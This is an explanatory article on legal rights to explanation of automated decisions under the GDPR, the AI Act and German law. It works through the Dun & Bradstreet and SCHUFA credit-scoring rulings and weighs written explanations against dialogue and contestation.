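# Legal rights to explanation: written documents, dialogue and contestation

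## What the law asks to be explained, and the ways of doing it

A right to explanation entitles a person to learn how an automated decision about them was made. A decision is automated when software makes it without meaningful human involvement. The best-known source of such a right is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal-data law that has applied since May 2018. Other laws cover credit, work, public benefits and online platforms. Much of the dispute about these laws is over whether an organisation can meet its duty by sending a document, or must also let the person question the decision and get it changed.

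*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) starts from the example of a woman whose bank used software to decide to refuse her a loan. The bank's letter gives two reasons, an insufficient credit history and a high ratio of debt to income. The paper points out that she still cannot check whether the bank assessed her data accurately, test whether a change would alter the outcome, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

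The bank could send her a fuller document. Static documentation, such as a notice, a letter or a technical file, is an explanation that an organisation fixes in advance or issues once, and that the reader cannot question. Or the bank could offer a dialogue, in which an employee or a chatbot answers her questions about her own case, such as which debts the software counted and why an account she closed still matters. Or it could allow contestation, in which she argues that the refusal was wrong to someone with the power to reverse it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) describes contestation as the ability to contest, appeal or challenge algorithmic decisions. A bank could offer all three, but each costs money, and few banks will offer more than the law requires.

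### What the GDPR requires

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the organisation responsible for processing personal data is the controller, which here is the bank. Article 13 requires the controller to inform people when it collects data from them. Article 14 requires it to inform them within a month when it gets their data elsewhere, for instance from a credit bureau. Article 15 lets the applicant ask at any time what data the bank holds about her, and the bank normally has a month to reply. All three articles use the same wording to require a controller that takes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 to disclose this, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person.

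Notices under Articles 13 and 14 normally go out before a decision is made, so they can describe a system only in general terms. A request under Article 15 can come after a decision. *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025) recounts that the EU's Court of Justice has read that article as a genuine right to an explanation of the specific decision.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, reads this as a prohibition, which binds the controller even if nobody complains. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, which Sarra discusses, human review exempts a decision from the article only if the reviewer has real authority to assess the result and change it.

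The prohibition has three exceptions. A controller may fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide suitable safeguards, including at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automation, the statute must provide its own safeguards, which Article 22 does not list. Someone whose benefits are decided by software under a statute may therefore have weaker protection than a bank customer. Sarra replies that courts already hear challenges to such decisions, which is true but of limited help to people who cannot afford to go to court.

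The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 but not in Article 22. Recitals are introductory remarks that guide how the regulation is read but are not binding. Recital 71 lists specific information, human intervention, a chance for the person to express their view, an explanation of the decision reached, and a right to challenge it. The legislators did not rank these items. They also did not settle on what grounds a challenge succeeds, who should judge it, or what must happen if the applicant is right.

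This text may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that full automation could then count as necessary for a contract even where a human could take the same decision. The proposal would also let controllers resist some access requests. Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) explains that an employer, for example, could argue that a worker wanted her data as evidence for an employment dispute and not for data protection. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position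 in October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has one too. For now the existing wording applies. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation, which people hold against the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system.

### Kinds of explanation and what a person can do with them

"Meaningful information" could mean many things. The table lists the terms lawyers and computer scientists use, with the refused applicant as the example throughout.

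| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A method that scores how much each input contributed to a model's output | "Your debts counted most against you, then your short credit history." |
| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change | "With €3,000 less debt you would have got the loan." |
| What-if access | Letting a person see what the model would decide if chosen inputs were different | She enters a lower debt herself and sees whether the refusal stands. |
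| Faithful explanation | One that matches how the system actually reached its output | The letter blames her debts, and her debts did lower the score. |
| Plausible explanation | One that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful | The letter blames her debts, which sounds right, but her postcode lowered the score. |
| Recourse | Accepting a decision as correct and learning what to change to get a different one next time | She pays off a credit card and applies again. |
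| Contestation | Arguing that a decision is wrong and asking for its review and reversal | She shows that one of the debts belongs to a woman with the same name. |

Recourse and contestation are easy to confuse because the same sentence can seem to serve both. "With €3,000 less debt you would have got the loan" helps an applicant who wants to reapply, but not one who never owed the money, because it assumes the bank's figure is correct.

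An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is wrong. If the bank rejected the application because of another woman's debt, a letter that gives the debt as the reason is faithful. It is also the best letter the applicant could receive, because it points her to the mistake. Predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different decisions for the same person, is a harder case. A faithful account of the bank's model will not reveal that another, equally accurate model would have approved her.

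In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) also distinguish between explaining a decision and justifying it. An explanation is judged against the facts about the system, while a justification is judged against norms outside it. If the bank tells the applicant that the software took her age into account, that partly explains why she was rejected, but under anti-discrimination law a bare reference to age doesn't justify the decision. The bank would have to connect it to a permissible policy, such as requiring borrowers to be of legal age and to finish repaying before they retire.

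### The case for contestation

Stewart's argument starts from who controls the information. An organisation chooses what to explain, whereas a person who contests a decision chooses the questions and tests the answers. Stewart describes five ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no reasons; she gets reasons but no evidence to check them against; she has evidence but no forum to take it to; the forum has no criteria for success; or she wins but nobody corrects the record. A duty to explain fixes only the first problem. To address the second, Stewart proposes a form of what-if access, in which people test how modified inputs change the decision without seeing the model's internals.

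Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, to examine how closely access to evidence correlates with success. Among the cases that had ended, challengers with full or partial access obtained a judgment, a substantial settlement or a regulator's finding in 101 of 109, while those with no access did so in 1 of 11. Six of the eight failures with access were platform cases, which the challengers lost because US law shields platforms from liability regardless of how much evidence is disclosed.

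The gap is striking, but as Stewart concedes, selection almost certainly explains much of it: people with good cases and good lawyers are more likely to get the evidence. Eleven cases are also very few, and one researcher did all the coding. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access whenever the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is close to recording that they had a decent case. The figures are consistent with the argument for evidence but are not enough to establish it on their own.

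Sarra argues from the wording of the GDPR, starting with a puzzle in which the applicant loses her right to contest whether or not she first asks for human intervention. If she asks for it, and an employee looks at the file and confirms the refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated. The bank can then claim that Article 22 no longer applies, and that the right to contest has gone with it. If she contests at once instead, the bank might handle her objection with software. That produces a new automated decision, which she may contest, again before software. Only a request for a human ends this cycle, and making that request loses her the right to contest, as in the first case.

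Sarra's solution is to rank the safeguards. Human intervention gives the least protection and contestation the most. A stronger right includes the weaker ones, and a person who has used a weaker right can still use a stronger one. He supports the ranking with the history of the word "contestation". In Roman law the *litis contestatio* was the stage at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute, so that a judge could decide it. A right to contest in this sense includes a right to be heard, a right to evidence, and a decision-maker equally distant from both sides. If an employee checks that the software ran properly and confirms its output without speaking to the applicant, the employee has intervened, but nobody has heard the applicant's challenge. Because applicants cannot argue against reasons they do not know, Sarra treats the explanation in Recital 71 as an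 implied condition of Article 22(3).

That last step is persuasive, but the demand for an equidistant judge is less so, because Article 22(3) places the duty on the controller. The bank therefore hears complaints against itself, and the wording does not require it to act as a neutral tribunal.

Bayamlioğlu (2022), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, also makes contestation the core remedy and asks how much transparency it needs. He distinguishes two layers. The first is information a person can read and understand, roughly what Articles 13 to 15 require. It soon reaches its limits, because some systems are too complex to put into words and because firms have competitive secrets to keep or fear that people will game the system. The right to contest also relies on a second layer of work by other people, which does not depend on the applicant's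 understanding: the design of interpretable models, oversight by institutions, and expert scrutiny of the algorithm.

American writers start from due process, the constitutional principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it deprives them of something important. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that US proposals had mostly aimed to regulate whole systems in advance, and they argue for adding an individual right to contest. They classify contestation schemes by whether they set precise rules or open-ended standards, and by whether they emphasise procedure or give people substantive rights. Article 22(3) seems to lean towards standards and procedure, since it requires "suitable measures" and does not specify outcomes. This combination leaves a controller the most room to do little.

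One person's challenge can also benefit the public. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that, in government systems, it can expose an error that affects many others and so save money in the long run. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, extend the idea to professionals who work with such software. A doctor or financial adviser who can only read an explanation of the system's advice is poorly placed to correct it, so Mulligan and colleagues want designs and governance that keep users critically engaged with the system over time.

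What would a contest look like step by step? Dignum and colleagues model it as a formal dialogue between the affected person and a representative of the institution. They treat the software as a black box, visible only through its inputs and outputs, and they write each argument as a premise and a conclusion in a language that both sides have agreed on. The two sides take turns:

1. The representative asserts the decision: the applicant should not get the loan. This is a bare supposition, the weakest kind of argument.
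2. The applicant asserts the opposite. In effect she has asked "why?", and the representative must now produce a reason.
3. The representative links the conclusion to a fact: she cannot have a youth loan because she is over 18.
4. She replies with a stronger link: she can have one, because she is under 25 and unemployed. It is stronger if the loan's conditions contain that exception.
5. The representative attacks her premise with something observed: her identity card shows that she is 26. Arguments from perceived facts are normally the strongest, though she may still show that someone misread the card.

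Successive arguments alternately defeat and reinstate the decision. The appeal succeeds if the representative runs out of adequate replies and fails if the applicant does. The applicant may also argue that the decision is unfair, that the institution applied the wrong norm, or that it approved someone just like her. The model is a proposal that its designers have not yet tried on real appeals. Someone must still decide which arguments outrank others, and for automatic arbitration the institution would have to list the admissible arguments, though Dignum and colleagues would allow people to contest that list. An applicant who wants to argue from similar cases also has to know about them, so Stewart's problem of evidence arises again.

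### The case for documents

To do any of this, an applicant has to notice that something is wrong, find the time, ask the right questions and persist when the answers are poor. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, on public services in India and the United States, describes contesting as burdensome and liable to fail when applicants have no support. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, who analysed submissions about a proposed set of AI principles, found respondents worried that people differ in their ability to contest decisions, so contestation cannot be the only tool. Shy, busy and inarticulate applicants receive a letter in the same form as everyone else, and if they don't understand it, they can show it to a relative or an adviser who does.

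Equal treatment is a separate reason to use written documents. How much someone learns from a conversation depends on who asks and who answers, and organisations can reserve the better conversations for customers they value. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the exemption of elites from automated treatment, such as human review of content moderation for a select few. If a uniform notice is bad, everyone who receives it has the same complaint, and a regulator can deal with it once.

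Documents also last. A court can read the letter two years later, and an auditor can compare a thousand letters with the model's outputs and count how many give the wrong reason. An organisation can log its dialogues too, but the answers vary with the questions, which makes them harder to compare, and a telephone call may leave no record. If a letter gives a false explanation, an applicant who contests the decision has a fixed statement to challenge.

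Letters also cost less than conversations. Once a bank has built a template, each additional letter costs almost nothing, whereas each conversation takes up an employee's time. Chatbots narrow this difference, though a bank that wants accurate answers has to check what they tell people. Part of the saving is only apparent, because an applicant who gets a confusing letter has to work out what it means herself.

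The chief objection to documents is that the controller writes them. Metikoš argues that controllers have an interest in not being held to account, and that an explanation may work as a "procedural sedative", calming people without helping them to contest anything. He adds that the GDPR gives a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This objection is serious, but it applies at least as much to dialogue. Metikoš cites research on procedural justice in which people valued taking part in a procedure whether or not it affected the result. An agreeable conversation may therefore calm an applicant more than a letter would, without changing the refusal.

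Some procedures may also spare people from having to contest a decision. *Contestability on the Margins* describes a US example in which applicants with criminal records had the right to supply context before officials could deny them. The officials had to ask for it, so applicants did not need to know that they could object.

### Four tests

Whether a letter, a conversation or a review serves the applicant depends on four questions:

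1. Does the person understand? She should be able to say why she was refused and what she can do about it, which is more than finding the text clear. Stanford CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* ties the opportunity to challenge a government decision to the capacities and circumstances of the person concerned, so an explanation that satisfies a lawyer may still fail her.
2. Is the explanation true? It has to be faithful to the system, and someone other than the organisation that wrote it should be able to check. Her own satisfaction is no evidence either way.
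3. Can a wrong decision be reversed? That takes a forum, a person with authority to change the result, and an actual correction afterwards. An applicant can understand a true explanation completely and still be without the loan.
4. Who bears the work? Somebody has to spot the error, gather the evidence and pay for the time. The bank holds the records and chose the software, but under a bare right to contest most of that labour falls to the applicant.

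## Credit scores before the courts: Dun &amp; Bradstreet and SCHUFA

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) argued that it did not. The paper distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision about someone. Notices under Articles 13 and 14 can give only the general explanation, and Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which suggests decisions still to come. The European Parliament had asked for the binding text to include a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but the final version mentioned it only in the non-binding Recital 71. Wachter and colleagues regretted the gap and recommended closing it.

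Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it and helps her use her other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could fully explain how a system works in general without also explaining its individual decisions. Many scoring systems always produce the same output from the same inputs, so someone who fully understands such a system and knows what data went in can work out why it produced her result.

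Under the first reading, a bank that refuses a loan must describe what its software considers, such as debts and credit history, while the second requires it to tell the applicant that her own debts led to the refusal. The EU's highest court largely adopted the second reading in Dun & Bradstreet, a case about a phone contract.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2025, a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret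 it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

The bureau had told CK only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that nobody could understand from this how the bureau had arrived at the score.

In an invented example, the bureau averages three factors, each worth between 0 and 100, and CK gets 80 for her date of birth, 10 for her address and 60 for her sex. Her score is (80 + 10 + 60) / 3 = 50, below the operator's minimum of 55. If the bureau tells her only that the factors are weighted equally, she doesn't learn the three values or that her address lowered her score.

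In the real case, the score that the bureau disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, but according to the profile behind the operator's refusal, she could not afford €10 a month. Either the bureau had given her a different score from the one it gave the operator, or something in its account was wrong.

CK had won, but she still had no explanation. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the 2019 decision, the City declined on the ground that the bureau had done enough, although the bureau had told her nothing new since losing. She sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna now had to work out what exactly it should order the bureau to hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

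- the personal data that went into the factors, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

In the invented example, CK would see from the values that her address had lowered her score, and from the intervals whether a flat two streets away would have scored higher. With the formula, she could recalculate her score. But a bureau could in principle devise a formula afterwards to fit her result, so the expert added, as a check, a list of scores that the bureau had computed by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. She could trust the formula if it reproduced those scores too.

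The Vienna court thought that only disclosure on this scale would let anyone verify what a controller says. In February 2022 it put a long list of questions to the Court of Justice, including whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can verify its accuracy from the information itself.

### What the ruling requires

The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025. It reasoned that the main purpose of the information in Article 15, for automated decisions, is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their point of view and contest the decision (paragraph 55). People cannot do either properly if they do not understand the reasons for the decision (paragraph 56). Article 15 therefore gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them (paragraph 57).

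That covers both kinds of explanation that Wachter and colleagues had separated. The court used Recital 71 as support but found the right in Article 15 itself, so it no longer matters much that recitals are not binding. The court's reasoning from purpose is close to that of Selbst and Powles.

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result (paragraph 58). The court arrived at this phrase partly by comparing translations. The English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish has a word for principles, and the court treated the versions as complementary.

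The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so a controller cannot simply send a complex formula or a description of every step (paragraph 59). It cannot refuse to explain its system on the grounds that the system is too complicated. It must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of her data the system used (paragraph 61).

As one example, the court said that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). This is a counterfactual explanation, and in the invented case it might read, "with an address in the next district you would have got the contract". Counterfactuals are of limited use for challenging a decision, partly because the controller chooses which change to report. CK could hardly have used one for recourse, since moving house to get a phone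 contract is impractical and she cannot change her date of birth. But she might have used one to contest the refusal. If it showed that a different sex or address would have reversed the decision, she would have had the beginnings of a discrimination complaint.

The court addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and her bad profile in two steps. If the bureau had never given her the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand it, because a profile that a controller generates about someone is itself personal data (paragraph 64). The bureau then had to explain why the two results differed, as part of the "meaningful information" it owed her (paragraph 65).

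Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion (paragraph 75). A controller that regards the information as secret must instead give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 and 76). The same procedure applies where the information contains other people's data, as the expert's list of comparison scores would have.

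### Whether CK can check the answer

A bureau can satisfy the judgment with one well-written letter and does not have to enter into a dialogue. If the letter raises a new question, CK can make another request, which the GDPR allows at "reasonable intervals".

The CJEU also left the Vienna court's question about accuracy largely unanswered. It dealt with that question together with the ones about content, and said that people may verify whether their personal data are correct, which Article 15 guarantees separately (paragraph 63). This helps someone whose file contains another woman's debt, but not someone who suspects that the explanation is false although the data are right. The CJEU did not take up the expert's list of comparison scores.

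Metikoš directs his "procedural sedative" criticism at this judgment. He argues that by excluding what a lay person would find too technical, the court left controllers to produce and select the explanations of their own conduct. Even an honest controller would struggle to explain some models, because methods for interpreting black-box systems can yield several conflicting explanations of the same model. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefers to call such explanations approximations. Without the technical material, no outsider can tell a good explanation from a bad one. When the stakes are high, Metikoš would prefer the law to push controllers towards simple models that people can interpret directly.

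Metikoš's claim that the GDPR gives no right to an accurate explanation is too strong as a statement of law. The court referred to the procedure and principles "actually applied", and repeated the phrase in its answer, so a bureau that describes some other procedure has not complied. In paragraph 65, the court applied this to Dun & Bradstreet, which must explain how it reached the actual profile and not only the favourable score. Metikoš also reads the passage on formulas more harshly than its wording requires. The court held that the "mere communication" of a formula is not enough, but it did not forbid a national court to order a plain explanation for the person and a formula for her expert.

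In practice Metikoš has the stronger argument, because the duty of accuracy can help only once someone notices that an explanation is inaccurate. CK noticed because she had a good score but was refused anyway. If the bureau had sent her a poor score with the same sentence about equal weighting, nothing would have looked wrong. The trade-secret procedure does let someone other than the owner examine the method, but only when the controller claims a secret. A bureau that sends a bland, false letter and claims no secret may never have to show its method to anyone, unless a complaint gives a data protection authority a reason to use its power to demand it.

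Metikoš also predicts that controllers will use the detour through authorities and courts to "delay, delay, delay", since those bodies are already overworked. CK's case supports his prediction. More than five years passed between the decision she won in October 2019 and the ruling in Luxembourg, after which her case returned to Vienna.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

The phone company refused CK a contract, not Dun & Bradstreet. The same division of labour had already produced a different gap in Germany. The credit bureau SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people by its own count, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). It sells scores to banks, phone companies and shops. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes what followed as ping-pong, in which the bank pointed to the score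 and SCHUFA answered that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's credit scoring in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had turned down a loan applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had scored them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual inputs and their weights secret. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition, as Sarra does. Metikoš, who is largely critical of the later judgment, credits this one with closing a glaring loophole.

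But it left a problem of proof, because the explanation depends on how much weight a bank gave to the score, and a rejected customer cannot see the bank's internal procedures.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held on 11 June 2026 that a man was not entitled to an explanation from a credit bureau merely because the bureau might have contributed to an automated decision about him. A mail-order company had looked up his credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the bureau for an explanation. A lower court found for him because the bureau's customers use such scores to decide whether to allow payment by invoice or instalments, and a bad score can lead to an automatic refusal. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed because the lower court had never established that any company had taken a particular decision about him.

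### The German judgments of October 2026

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, faced the same question in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25), which it heard in June and decided on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the legal reasoning is almost identical in all four and only the facts differ.

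All four claimants had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023. Each letter listed the claimant's stored data and every score for the claimant that SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months. For each score, a table gave the date, a rating level, the probability that the person would pay as agreed, and a risk rating for each type of data. These types included past payment defaults, recent credit applications, current borrowing and the length of the credit history. Each letter also stated a "base score", a percentage with a theoretical maximum of 100.

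That is a detailed document by the standards of this field, but it was also baffling. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one of the letters, which listed probabilities sent to a single bank ranging from 2.13% to 22.43% without explaining why one figure was more than ten times the other. The man's base score was 20.22%. He sued for an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated his scores. The regional court in Chemnitz rejected his claim, but the Higher Regional Court in Dresden partly allowed it. SCHUFA had to disclose the weights of the criteria that most strongly influenced the score and explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly its informative value, but did not have to reveal the algorithm.

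The Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA, so the bureau formally won all four appeals. In its reasons, however, the court rejected several of SCHUFA's arguments that matter to people outside these cases.

SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether a score had actually harmed the claimant. As Pfitzer recounts, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that SCHUFA's calculation of the score is itself a solely automated decision. But Article 22 also requires a significant effect on the person, and the court finds such an effect only where someone relied mainly on the transmitted score when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract.

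So far this resembles the Austrian ruling. The German court, however, made the point easier for a claimant to prove. The claimant still bears the burden of proof, but the court was concerned that the right would be worthless in practice, because three parties are involved and none of them holds all the information. The claimant now only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company, or an affiliate, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. Under this rule, which Hubrig calls the rule of lightning and thunder, the court then presumes that the score was the main cause, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that.

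Suppose SCHUFA sends a bank a score on 3 May and the bank refuses a customer a credit card on 5 May. The customer can point to the two dates as evidence that the bank relied on the score. If the bank actually refused because he had no residence permit, SCHUFA will have to find this out and prove it, presumably with the bank's help. The court rejected the argument that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because such a duty doesn't show how much they rely on the score in practice. On these points, the court departed from stricter rulings by six higher regional courts. Lower courts will presumably have to decide how soon after the score a refusal must come for the timing to count as evidence.

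The first of the two dates will often come from SCHUFA's own letter, whose table is good evidence of when the bureau sent a score. Written documents can therefore be useful as evidence even when, like this table, they explain little to their readers. The table went back only twelve months, so someone who waits too long before asking may lose the entry they need.

#### Ratings, weights and the base score

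Where Article 22 applies, the 2023 letters were inadequate. According to Pfitzer, the court held that SCHUFA cannot just list types of data and rate each one on a scale that starts at "++". It must explain the criteria for these ratings and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores.

The last requirement is the closest any of these courts has come to asking for a dialogue. A person who sees 2.13% and 22.43% in the same table will want to know why they differ. SCHUFA has to anticipate that question and answer it in the letter, but it does not have to answer follow-up questions.

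The Federal Court of Justice followed the Court of Justice on formulas and trade secrets, and it rejected SCHUFA's general objection that explaining ratings and weights would reveal a secret.

For traditional credit scores, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to explanation than technology. According to Blasek (2025), in slides for a law conference, SCHUFA had been giving people general information, their scores and the broad type of method, such as logistic regression, but not which data entered the calculation with what weight. In logistic regression, the software multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total, *z*, into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Each product is that input's exact contribution to the total. A bureau that scores people this way can therefore explain a score faithfully from its own model, and Metikoš's worry about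 contradictory approximations applies mainly to more opaque systems.

The court held that the GDPR does not entitle anyone to an explanation of a score's *Aussagekraft* (informative value), because evidence on the scientific soundness of a scoring model goes beyond the right of access. A claimant may learn how SCHUFA calculated his score but not how often such scores are wrong. He can therefore argue that SCHUFA misapplied its method to him, but will find it much harder to argue that the method is poor.

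SCHUFA says that it calculates the base score only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to anyone else. If that is true, no company can have relied on the score, and the right to an explanation does not cover it. The slightly absurd result is that SCHUFA may not have to explain to consumers the one score it produces specially for them.

The Dresden court must now establish whether SCHUFA transmitted the base scores and whether each score was followed by an unfavourable decision. The claimants must redraft their demands because the Federal Court of Justice found the terms "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* too vague for a court order. Three years after the letters, none of the four has had a final ruling on what SCHUFA must tell them.

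Hubrig accepts that the presumption is a real gain but objects to its condition. People who simply want to know how the bureau calculates their scores get no account of the weights until they have lost a loan or a flat, which in her view reduces the right of access to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Her practical point is hard to dispute, since someone planning to apply for a mortgage would much rather find an error beforehand. But she overlooks that anyone can still ask for the stored data, which would show a wrong entry without any explanation of the weights. The text of the GDPR also gives her some support. Articles 13 and 14 require information about the logic before any decision has harmed anyone, and the CJEU treats those duties and the right of access in Article 15 as a single whole. However, all three articles tie the duty to automated decisions within Article 22 and add "at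 least in those cases", which permits a broader duty but does not impose one.

### A new score and a new rule

The letters in these cases describe a score that SCHUFA has been replacing since spring 2026 with one based on twelve criteria. BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*, on an industry association's website, dates the launch of a SCHUFA account for private individuals to December 2025. According to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, SCHUFA's website also has a simulator in which people can trace how some of the criteria produce a score. This modest what-if access can give users a sense of what raises or lowers a score. To check a decision, though, a person would need to run the model the bureau actually used on the record it holds, with every criterion included.

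The complaints that vzbv collected from advice centres between March and May 2026 suggest how people have reacted to the new score. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts got 695 points and felt wronged. Others had dropped from "excellent" to "acceptable" without changing anything in their lives. The change of scale may explain part of these drops, since SCHUFA had said the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

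Some people who asked SCHUFA questions received a general account of the procedure that did not answer their specific questions. One wrote in early April and had heard nothing by early May. Another wanted to correct the age of his home address in the file, but SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and it did not tell him where the wrong information had come from. A third, who asked for a review, was told that the score was correct and could not be changed. The federation selected these cases because they were striking, and it warns that they do not show how common such problems are. They do show that being able to write to a company is of little use if the company does not have to give a specific answer.

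Knowing the criteria also changed what people complained about. "What has my flat got to do with my finances?" asked one. A 22-year-old objected to being penalised for his short history, and several people resented losing points for switching to a cheaper provider. These people understand the explanation, at least in outline, but dispute the justification, and a right to a clearer explanation gives them no forum to challenge it.

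A new German statute deals with some of it in advance. Parliament adopted § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 17 April 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. The Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), the German government's reply to a parliamentary inquiry, describes it as detailed rules on which categories of data may go into a score, along with transparency duties. A February draft would have banned the use of address data without exception, and the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to that ban. Limiting the inputs protects even people who never ask for anything, which a letter or a hearing cannot do. But vzbv notes that individuals will still enforce their own rights through the GDPR, so the October judgments remain relevant under the new rule. Consumer credit law adds further duties for lenders.

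The Digital Omnibus may still change the GDPR. The European Commission's proposal would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may take them, though an early Council draft dropped this change. Changing Article 22 would not by itself abolish the right to an explanation, because the duty to explain is in Article 15. The proposed limits on access requests may matter more to people like the four claimants in Dresden, since people who want to know how their scores were weighted so that they can argue with their bank might well have to defend their motives first.

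## The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive compared

The four people who sued SCHUFA must show that a company relied mainly on their scores, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions that software makes more or less alone. Two newer EU laws set a lower threshold. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, grants a right to explanation even where a human decides with a system's help. The revised Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers rights whenever a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing. The AI Act covers more areas of life, but hardly anyone can use its right to explanation yet, and that right, unlike the directive's, does not include a review of the decision.

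### Article 86 phrase by phrase

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act set requirements for the companies that build and use AI systems but, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), gave no rights to the people affected by those systems. Legislators added some during the negotiations, including the right to explanation in *Article 86*, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes online.

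The right belongs to "any affected person", who need not be the person whose data the system processed. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center that an Austrian ministry commissioned, interprets the right as one that even a company could use. An example might be a small firm that lost a contract because of the score a system gave its owner.

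The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, one that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant's own view of the harm therefore counts, though under the manual she should describe the harm in her request unless it is obvious. Lawyers disagree about whether a purely financial loss is enough. Since the Act expressly covers credit scoring, it would be odd to deny refused borrowers an explanation because their loss is only financial.

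She must ask the bank, which is the deployer, rather than the provider that developed the system. If a credit bureau runs the scoring system, then under the manual she could probably ask the bureau, on the theory that a score can be a preliminary decision. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in SCHUFA.

The article applies only if the bank decided "on the basis of the output" of the system. The output has to affect the decision, but a human may make that decision, so the bank cannot avoid the article by having an employee sign off on refusals.

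The system must also be a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex lists uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, migration and essential services, including assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of the annex. A listed system can be exempt from high-risk status if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work or does preparatory work for an assessment, but never if it profiles people, as credit scoring normally does. Some simple algorithms may not count as AI under the Act at all.

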